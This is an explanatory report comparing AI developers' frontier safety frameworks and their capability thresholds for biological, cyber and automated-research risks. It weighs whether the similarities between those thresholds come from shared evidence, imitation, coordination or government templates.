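# Why AI developers' safety thresholds resemble one another: shared evidence, industry coordination or imitation

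## What are frontier safety frameworks, and how many companies have published one?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable, or "frontier", models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In most of them, the developer's main promise is that if a model proves to have a specified dangerous capability, the developer will add specified protections, or hold the model back until it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these promises if-then commitments. The "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the framework requires more safeguards, further assessment or a halt.

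Many of these thresholds are similar. Several companies have set almost the same biological threshold: a model that helps someone with little training make a weapon. They may have relied on the same evidence, coordinated, or copied one another. The explanation matters because matching thresholds are a much better sign that the threshold is in the right place if the companies judged independently than if they copied.

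### One biological threshold, step by step

A framework has four steps: a threat model, a capability threshold, an evaluation, and then a safeguard or a halt. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in the April 2025 version of its framework, includes all four. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the threshold in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

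A threat model describes a plausible way for an AI model's abilities to lead to a catastrophe. Here, a person who wants to cause mass harm has some technical schooling but lacks the practical knowledge to make a dangerous agent, and the AI model supplies that knowledge. OpenAI keeps a threat model of this kind for each category of risk it tracks, and its internal Safety Advisory Group approves each one.

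OpenAI derives a threshold called High from that story. A model reaches High when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Known" excludes newly designed agents, which belong to a higher threshold called Critical. "Counterfactual" means that the model's help counts only to the extent that the novice could not have found it with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. High is an example of a novice-uplift threshold, which a model reaches when it significantly helps people with little expertise to make or use a biological weapon.

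A threshold is written in words and can't be tested directly, so the developer has to choose tasks and scores to stand in for it. This choice is the threshold's operationalisation. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, in several ways. It ran uplift trials to judge how much access to the model helped novices, tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. OpenAI's own tests put its research agent, deep research, close to a threshold. Before adding safeguards, the company judged that the system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

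Such results are common, and they make it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or said they could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A developer may therefore act on a threshold without having shown that its model has crossed it.

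At High, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to apply security controls while it is still building the model. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Across the industry, frameworks commonly rely on deployment mitigations and security measures. Deployment mitigations, such as limits on who may use a model and for what, keep users from reaching the dangerous ability. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Frameworks may also call for a halt if neither kind of protection is ready in time. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

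It is hard to judge from the document alone how firmly this last step binds a company. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded the framework of Elon Musk's xAI as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers. Eight months later the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

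### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other resources available. Those other resources are the baseline. In its simplest form,

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with the baseline alone}).$$

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model's uplift looks large. Suppose 10 novices in 100 complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25 do so with last year's AI models, and 30 do so with a new one. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over last year's models. A developer who always compared each release with the one before might never see a large uplift. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises this worry about frameworks that assess what a model "uniquely" enables, because comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually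 make intolerable risk look normal.

The worry about a shifting baseline does not apply to every biological threshold. OpenAI compares against a fixed year, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. But a single company can be inconsistent across types of risk. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI specifies no counterfactual for either of its two cyberattack thresholds.

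Google DeepMind also measures something slightly different from the chance that one person succeeds. Its biological threshold turns on additional expected harm "at severe scale" from actors with low to medium resources. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as a product, taken separately for each route $j$ that an attack might follow and then added up:

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right).$$

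$N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ is the chance that each one succeeds, and $h$ is the harm if it does. The superscript 0 marks the baseline. A model can raise the total by making each attempt more likely to succeed, which is uplift in the narrow sense, or by leading people to try who otherwise wouldn't have. When the same researchers applied the formula to biology, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.

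Two developers could publish the same threshold and still act at different points, because the wording leaves room for interpretation. Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk using qualitative descriptions, an approach it defends as flexible. xAI and the coding start-up Magic use benchmark scores. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot inspect, which makes it difficult for them to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

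### From the first policy to the Paris summit

METR proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September, which METR's *Published company policies* lists as version 1.0. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) applied the duty to publish to companies that had "not done so already", which excluded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Seoul text may have influenced later frameworks, but it cannot have been the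 source of these three, which predate it.

The governments set the AI Action Summit in France, in early 2025, as the deadline for publication. The deadline seems to have prompted many of the signatories to publish. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By March 2025, just after the summit, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included eleven. Magic and the South Korean internet company Naver had published in the middle of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the Canadian developer Cohere and the Abu Dhabi group G42 published theirs in the first days of February 2025, shortly before the summit, though xAI's was still marked as a draft. The chipmaker NVIDIA became the twelfth company on METR's list later that year.

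Six companies published within days of one another, facing the same deadline, so they had little chance to copy one another's finished texts. But each had at least three older frameworks to consult. The publication dates are therefore limited evidence about imitation.

### Twenty signatories and twelve frameworks

The number of companies that have signed the Seoul commitments has never matched the number that have published a framework. Sixteen companies signed originally, and four joined later. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records one addition of new organisations, on 7 February 2025. A comparison of the original list of signatories with METR's later one shows that the four are Magic, NVIDIA and two Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax. The table shows the position in December 2025, based on that month's copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety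 Policies*.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Whether to count IBM and Samsung is a judgement call. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but didn't set out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR left both out of its count of twelve. It included Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, although by its own analysis none of their frameworks contains capability thresholds. Cohere's, for example, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. That leaves nine companies whose thresholds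 can be compared.

The total did not change in 2026. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collects the public versions of every framework he could trace, and in September it still covered twelve developers, with 43 versions between them. Seven of the twelve had issued at least two labelled versions, and Anthropic had reached its ninth. Zhu was tracking revisions rather than searching for new frameworks, so his count is weaker evidence that no thirteenth company has published one than a fresh search would be.

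New laws have so far increased the number of documents but not the number of companies publishing them. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar acts. All three define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that figure, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, so the duty falls mostly on companies that had already published a framework.

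On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presents as its response to the California law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described the company as the first major developer to detail such plans. In May 2026, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to align with the three state laws. Zhu treats Anthropic's second document as a companion to its main policy. This is the sensible way to count, because a tally of documents would exceed twelve and include the same firms twice.

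The scope of California's law may still change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists two choices California must make as it implements the law: which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. In Europe, a company can have a framework without making it public. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

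That leaves six signatories with no published framework: Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax in China. There is direct evidence from 2026 for two of them. The Future of Life Institute, with information up to 3 June, stated that Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had no framework, and told Mistral to publish "a full safety framework". The evidence for the other four is METR's list of December 2025 and Zhu's unchanged total.

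Alibaba and DeepSeek have published no framework either, but they never signed the Seoul commitment to do so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Chinese pledge of December 2024, in which seventeen companies, including these two, committed to assess models before release. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote a Chinese framework with thresholds in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and they offered it as a model for developers to adopt.

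## How alike are the thresholds?

The twelve published frameworks have many of the same parts and cover many of the same risks. Their biological thresholds are similar in general meaning but differ on who counts as a novice, which weapons matter and what the baseline is. The tests for whether a model has reached a threshold differ most. Any explanation of the similarity has to fit this pattern of weaker agreement at finer levels of detail.

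### Structure and choice of risks

In December 2025, METR checked each of the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight and a plan for later revisions. All but Naver's cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, the timing of evaluations and conditions for halting deployment each appear in nine frameworks, and conditions for halting development appear in eight. In seven, the company commits to bringing out a model's full abilities during testing, so that a low score doesn't just reflect weak effort by the testers.

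Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The others lack different elements. Magic has capability thresholds but no conditions for halting deployment, and the reverse is true of Naver. Amazon lacks only the conditions for halting development.

METR's count records only whether an element is present, so it doesn't measure how firm the commitments are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The paper also combines the highest mark any company earned on each criterion, which gives 54%. If the frameworks were near copies of one another, this combined score would barely exceed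 Anthropic's. The 20-point gap suggests that the companies have made their firmest commitments on different subjects. Some of the gap is probably noise, because picking the highest of twelve marks favours those that were too generous.

The companies are more alike in what they leave out. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and almost all scored zero on looking for types of risk that nobody has listed yet.

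The frameworks overlap heavily in the risks they cover. Of the twelve in METR's table, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, ten cover cyberattacks and six cover automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of further models. They differ more on other risks. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation, and only Magic treats a model's ability to copy and sustain itself as a separate threat.

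Even the weapons category differs between developers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, xAI and NVIDIA cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI and Meta set thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and G42 and Magic only for biological ones. Anthropic covered all four kinds in December 2025, but by April 2026 its thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons.

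Few companies explain why they leave risks out. Stelling and colleagues scored only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% for their reasons. A shared omission is therefore hard to interpret. Two companies may both leave out manipulation because they studied it and judged it minor, or because neither studied it.

OpenAI has since widened its list. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks named in the EU's code of practice. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets out no risk tiers for it.

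The three frameworks without capability thresholds don't fit the common pattern. NVIDIA bases a model's risk category on its abilities, intended use and autonomy, and lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Naver mentions biochemical weapons only as an example of misuse. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because, it says, studies of their likelihood are "limited in their methodological maturity". Cohere's choice shows that a company could consider some of the usual risks and decline to adopt them.

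### Eight biological thresholds

Eight of the nine frameworks with capability thresholds describe a person or group that a model might help towards a biological weapon. The table compares the threshold closest to novice uplift in each framework.

| Company and date of wording | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December 2025 | Someone who is not a subject expert | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |
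| Anthropic, April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential | None in the wording |
| G42, December 2025 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon | None in the wording |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale with a CBRN weapon | A world without generative AI |
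| Magic, December 2025 | A non-expert with malicious intent | Synthesise a viable pandemic agent | None in the wording |
| Meta, December 2025 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Carry out the complex work needed for a known, medium-impact chemical or biological weapon | Publicly available research or tools |
| Microsoft ("high" risk), December 2025 | Someone of medium skill, such as a science or engineering education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | None in the wording |
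| OpenAI (High), May 2026 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known chemical or biological threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |

Some of these texts have changed or are about to. Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.0 of its framework, which version 3.1 replaced in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version adds "tracked" levels, at which the company begins assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI's May 2026 document keeps its April 2025 threshold almost unchanged. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using that framework on 1 September to classify a new model, Astra.

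The thresholds in the table share the idea that a model becomes dangerous when it lets people without specialist training do what previously required specialists. But the companies' labels for these people don't consistently match their level of expertise. OpenAI calls someone with a science degree a novice, while Microsoft calls them medium-skilled and reserves "low-skilled" for its critical level. G42's threshold describes someone who knows less, so a model may have to supply more help before it reaches that threshold. Google DeepMind describes the person's resources and doesn't mention expertise. Anterola and colleagues infer that it means someone with a similar level of expertise, but a trained biologist with little money would also fit the description.

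The thresholds also differ in which weapons and stages of an attack they cover. Suppose a model can help a chemistry undergraduate make a known chemical agent but not release it. The model would reach OpenAI's threshold, which covers the creation of known threats, but not Amazon's, which requires help with deployment as well as production. It would not reach Magic's or G42's either, because both concern biological weapons. Magic's threshold is also much more demanding, because it requires a model that could help with a pandemic agent.

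Baselines vary just as widely. In May 2025 Anthropic, like OpenAI, used a fixed year as its baseline, asking what a novice with funding and up to a year to work could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Its April 2026 wording contains no such comparison. Amazon and Meta compare against whatever is currently available, which leaves them open to the problem of a shifting baseline.

### One threshold or many?

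Sources disagree about whether these are versions of one threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, described the biological thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as "slight variations on the same core" threshold in its *Issue Brief* (2025). In the Forum's version, a model reaches the threshold when it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. But Anterola and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that companies' thresholds "differ substantially" and that companies had set them ad hoc, with limited justification.

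The two judgements are mostly about different things. The Forum described the general meaning of one threshold, for one type of risk, in six frameworks. Anterola and colleagues examined only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but they covered cyberattacks and automated AI research as well as biology, and they looked at tests as well as wording. They largely agree with the Forum on the novice threshold, having found that the three companies' wording had converged on the same general meaning.

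The Forum sees this agreement as an emerging consensus, while Anterola and colleagues call the convergence "only textual" and regard agreement on vague phrasing as a weaker basis for a common standard than agreement on something measurable. The Forum's own analysis partly supports their view. The Forum acknowledges that companies describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without settling what those words mean, and that the right baseline is an open question. It also notes that only Amazon and Meta require reliable or consistent success, which a model might not achieve even if it occasionally helped a novice through every step.

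Each side also had reasons for its emphasis. The Forum represents the companies whose agreement it was describing. Its list includes only thresholds "where there is key consensus" and omits several of Meta's scenarios, so it looks more uniform than the frameworks do. Anterola and colleagues were arguing for common minimum thresholds, and that argument is stronger if existing thresholds differ. Their charge that companies set thresholds with little justification does have independent support, because Stelling and colleagues gave low marks for risk tolerance and for reasons to exclude risks.

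Timing may explain a small part of the disagreement. The Forum quoted a Google DeepMind threshold about helping a "low-resourced actor" to cause mass casualties. Four months later, the company had widened the threshold to cover actors with low or medium resources and restated it in terms of expected harm. The later version is still recognisably about helping novices, so the change doesn't undermine the Forum's reading of the biology thresholds.

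The thresholds are much less alike above the novice level. The Forum found full consensus only on low-skilled actors. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns expert-backed teams that could cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help. Google DeepMind had no equivalent in version 3.0 of its framework. G42 and Magic each combine novices and new weapons in a single threshold, which a model reaches by meeting either condition.

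### Cyberattacks and automated research

Companies' cyber thresholds match less closely than their biological ones, which is not what we would expect if companies were simply adopting a standard set. OpenAI has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can, among other things, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. Google DeepMind had one level in version 3.0, for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It had listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation, and it dropped the category in February 2026.

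Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm. A model could still meet only one of them, because OpenAI's level depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it adds. A model that automates attacks that criminals can already carry out cheaply might reach High while adding little harm.

Two models from April 2026 show the practical effect. In tests on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme of trusted access. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so Mythos's result triggered no requirements, although Anthropic remained free to restrict the model. A more capable model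 can therefore face fewer requirements, depending on which company's framework applies. This difference became more important in September 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at Critical, the top level of its cyber scale. Anterola and colleagues had found no equivalent to that level at either of the other companies.

The remaining companies' cyber thresholds also differ. According to METR, Magic's includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. It also includes a case in which a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing has a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. Amazon's covers someone with undergraduate-level knowledge using a model to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta's includes fraud and scams that cause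 widespread economic damage. xAI had no specific cyber threshold in December 2025. Independent testers had found its models less capable than a human professional, and the company was relying on its basic refusal policy.

The thresholds for automated AI research are worded very differently but are compatible. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase. OpenAI's higher threshold includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for "several months". Google DeepMind specifies only that progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates.

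Anterola and colleagues compared the first two by the extra progress each implies beyond the normal trend:

$$\text{extra progress} = (\text{speed-up} - 1) \times \text{duration}.$$

Anthropic defines its doubling as two years' normal progress in one, which is $(2-1) \times 12 = 12$ extra months of progress. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, its threshold also implies $(5-1) \times 3 = 12$ extra months. If it means six, the threshold implies 24 extra months, twice as many as Anthropic's.

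It also matters whether a company measures the speed of progress or the total. The researchers proposed a common threshold of five times normal speed for at least three months and tried it on Mythos Preview, using a composite of benchmark scores that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's models had been improving by about 16 points a year. In the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos, they improved at about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times as fast, which is well short of the proposed threshold. The speed did more than double, but only for about four and a half months, and the scores are not enough to establish that automation was the cause. The same results can therefore look close to one threshold and far from another, even when both imply the same total.

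### From wording to tests

Companies agree least on how to decide that a model has reached a biological threshold. Anterola and colleagues assessed seven possible measures of biological risk and recorded only one that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge. Only OpenAI used TroubleshootingBench, another test of laboratory knowledge, and only Anthropic ran expert uplift trials. In those trials Claude Opus 4.5 improved scores by a factor of 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so they can't really show which side of that line the model was on.

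The companies also reach their decisions differently. OpenAI decides in advance what level of test performance would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, then makes a judgement on all the evidence. Anthropic's April 2026 framework calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. The framework doesn't name the tests in advance.

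Anthropic has said that its published wording is a poor guide to its thresholds. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower biological threshold. It added that, under a literal reading, "many models already" met the higher one, because they gave significant help to the people the threshold described. Anthropic concluded that the wording did not match the risk it had in mind, not that those models were as dangerous as it had feared, and said it would probably revise the wording. A comparison of published wording therefore can't show how closely the thresholds Anthropic applies match those of other developers.

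The companies have also reached different decisions about their own models. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached its lower biological threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 later that year. Both described this as a precaution. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. These decisions don't show that Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to reach, because each company judged a different model. Showing that would require judging the same model under all three frameworks.

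Google DeepMind now has to decide whether each model has reached a newer tracked level, as well as the critical level above it. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, lists separate CBRN assessments for the two levels. A company that adds safeguards at the lower level may act at the same point as a competitor with a single, stricter threshold, even though their critical thresholds differ.

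xAI's measure is the least like the others. METR includes the company among the nine with capability thresholds, but its biological criterion is that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal test. This measures how reliably the model refuses, not how much it knows. A highly capable model can pass if it refuses consistently, while under the other eight frameworks the same knowledge could be the reason to add safeguards.

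## What could make different companies write similar thresholds?

Several different processes could lead companies to write thresholds that broadly agree but differ in detail. Social scientists have studied most of these processes in other settings, usually to explain why governments adopt similar policies or why organisations in the same field become more alike.

Research on how policies spread distinguishes convergence from diffusion. Gilardi (2016) uses "convergence" to mean the degree to which policies become more alike. Diffusion is a process of influence. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), an overview of how free markets and democracy spread between countries, defines it as one government's decisions depending systematically on the earlier choices of others. Two governments, or two companies, can converge without either influencing the other.

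### Seven explanations

Explaining why a company's threshold resembles one that another developer published earlier means identifying what would have had to be different for the company to write something else.

| Explanation | The company would have written a different threshold if... |
|---|---|
| Obvious solution | the danger itself had been different |
| Common evidence | the studies available to every company had pointed elsewhere |
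| Imitation | a leading company had written a different one |
| Coordination | the companies had not reached an understanding about what each would write |
| Government template | a government had required or suggested something else |
| Shared people | different staff, advisers or contractors had helped to write it |
| Competition | rivals' choices had not affected its customers, costs or reputation |

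Companies could write similar thresholds because the same concern is obvious to each of them without specialist research. Anyone who thinks about biological weapons might worry that a model could give a novice an expert's skills. Companies could also be relying on shared evidence, for example if each chose to focus on novices because a trial had found that novices gained more than experts.

To coordinate, companies must be in contact, and each company's choice must depend on what it expects the others to do. A company that reads a competitor's framework and follows it has imitated the competitor without coordinating with it.

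These causes can combine, which limits what the table can show. A company that had both a persuasive study and an industry leader to follow might have written the same threshold with only one of them. Even if it would have done so without the leader, the leader may still have influenced it.

### Where the explanations come from

In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that rational people make their organisations more alike as they try to change them, and attribute this to three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from other organisations that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers to copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training and contacts tend to regard the same practices as proper.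 These pressures correspond roughly to a government template, imitation and shared people.

DiMaggio and Powell link imitation to ambiguous goals and technical uncertainty. Capability thresholds involve both, since companies haven't settled how much uplift is too much and often can't tell whether a model provides that much. This is a good reason to take imitation seriously, but it doesn't show that imitation happened, because a company can face great uncertainty and still work out its own answer.

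Researchers who study diffusion usually distinguish learning, competition and emulation, and many add coercion. Learning occurs when new evidence changes a decision-maker's beliefs about what a policy will do. Simmons and colleagues give the example of someone weighing several hypotheses who at first thinks D is the most likely. A first round of data makes C look equally likely, and a second makes C look the most likely. Decision-makers who see consistent data will tend to settle on the same answer, although that answer is not guaranteed to be true.

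Shared evidence could lead two AI developers to similar thresholds without their consulting each other. One might at first worry mainly about experts who design new pathogens, and the other about novices. If both then read trials in which AI helped novices far more than experts, both might set a threshold based on how much a model helps novices.

However, the usual test for learning is hard to apply to such thresholds. Simmons and colleagues would look for measurable success in one country followed by adoption elsewhere. For privatisation, success might mean faster growth or more investment. A safety threshold has no comparable measure of success. If no biological attack follows, the threshold may have worked, or nobody may have been planning an attack. Uplift trials and model evaluations provide evidence about the danger, but little about how well a given threshold controls it.

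In emulation, evidence of success matters much less. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) describe governments adopting a policy model because their peers value it, because it gives them legitimacy or because people widely accept it as the appropriate response. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) likewise defines emulation by how appropriate a policy seems. Emulation doesn't require uncertainty, so a company with firm views about the right threshold could still publish a more respectable one. "Imitation" in the table covers both motives because in both cases the follower's threshold depends on the leader's.

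A powerful state or lender can coerce others into adopting a policy by attaching threats or money to it. Coercion can also be softer, as when a powerful government's policy becomes a focal point, the option everyone expects everyone else to choose when several would do. A voluntary government text could influence companies this way without penalising any of them. According to Simmons and colleagues, researchers who want to demonstrate coercion should identify the powerful actor, show that it favoured the policy and trace how it exerted influence. They would also expect the strongest effect on those who depend most on that actor.

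Competition can spread policies among equals. Simmons and colleagues describe governments that can maintain strict regulation as long as their rivals do the same. Once one government relaxes its rules, others may follow for fear of losing investment and jobs. An AI developer might similarly loosen a threshold because a competitor had done so. Developers could also compete by adopting stricter thresholds, if customers or outside raters rewarded strictness.

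The literature is less helpful on shared people and coordination, the other two explanations that involve contact between companies. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) describes a school of researchers who trace policy norms to communities of experts and to international organisations. That account fits the shared-people explanation, but it also overlaps with common evidence, because the same experts may produce the studies and advise companies on how to read them. Coordination falls largely outside the theory, since Simmons and colleagues describe diffusion as characteristically uncoordinated.

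In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) considers several of these explanations for the likeness between two essays that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic published within weeks of each other in late 2024. Both essays present highly capable AI as inevitable and imply that the company building it is indispensable. Barkett accepts that coordination, imitation and market pressure may each explain part of the likeness. But competitors have reasons to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the likeness also reflects the position the two companies share.

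This reasoning is weaker for thresholds. A company has less to gain from an unusual biological threshold than from a distinctive vision of the future, and it would have to defend that threshold alone. Even for the essays, comparing two companies in the same position can't show that companies in other positions would have written differently.

If the companies did all reach an obvious solution, Barkett's conclusion raises the awkward question of what problem they were solving. It may have been how to prevent a biological attack, or how to reassure governments and the public at an acceptable cost. Companies could all reach the same answer to the second problem and still put the threshold in the wrong place.

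### Cases that strain the categories

A company might copy a competitor's threshold word for word because its own biologists have studied the evidence and think the text is correct. This counts as shared evidence if the biologists would have rejected the text had the evidence gone against it, but as imitation if they would have approved anything plausible from that competitor, even though they reviewed it.

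Many real cases probably fall between independent judgment and copying. Experts who start from someone else's draft may look for errors without asking what they would have written from scratch. Their approval is some evidence that a threshold is sound, but weaker evidence than the same answer from experts who had never seen the draft.

An industry body that only circulates studies is another difficult case. If each member reads the studies and decides for itself, the body provides common evidence but there is no coordination in the sense used here, because no company's choice depends on what the others will do. Simmons and colleagues point out that decision-makers can't collect everything relevant and often rely on whatever their existing networks make available. So if the body left out studies that supported a different threshold, every member could reason carefully and still make the same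 mistake. Members are coordinating once they use the body to settle on a shared reading of the studies or to agree what each will publish.

Officials might also base a government template on a leading company's framework, and a later company might then follow the template without reading the framework. The later company's threshold would come indirectly from the leading company, so treating the leading company and the government as independent authorities would count one judgement twice.

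Finally, a biosecurity specialist might move from one developer to another and write a similar threshold at each. An outsider couldn't distinguish this from imitation, even by the phrasing, without knowing who wrote each text and when that person changed jobs.

### What each explanation predicts

The next table lists the findings to expect if each explanation were the main one. "Members" are companies that belong to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

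| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Citations | Where thresholds are most alike | Members and non-members | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious solution | When each company first faces the danger | Same meaning, different words | Few, or different ones | Where the danger is easiest to describe | No difference | Little change unless the danger looks different |
| Common evidence | After important studies | Same meaning, with terms from the studies | The same studies | Where evidence is strongest | No difference if both can read the studies | Companies revise in the same direction without waiting for a leader |
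| Imitation | After the leader publishes | The leader's distinctive phrases and arbitrary choices | The leader, or nobody | Where evidence is weakest | Little difference, since both can read the leader's text | Followers wait for the leader |
| Coordination | Together, after meetings or joint papers | Close to a jointly agreed text | The body's papers | Where the body has done most work | Members more alike, especially after joining | Members revise together |
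| Government template | After the government text, often near a deadline | The government's terms and categories | The government text | Where that text is most specific | Depends on who is subject to the text or signed it | Little change until the government revises its text |
| Shared people | After hires or contracts | Phrases from the person's earlier work | The adviser's work | In the adviser's specialism | Depends on who shares advisers | Companies revise when their advisers change their minds |
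| Competition | After a rival's move affects business or reputation | Alike on points that customers and raters notice | Rivals or ratings, if any | Where strictness costs or earns most | Depends on who competes with whom | Companies follow rivals even without new evidence |

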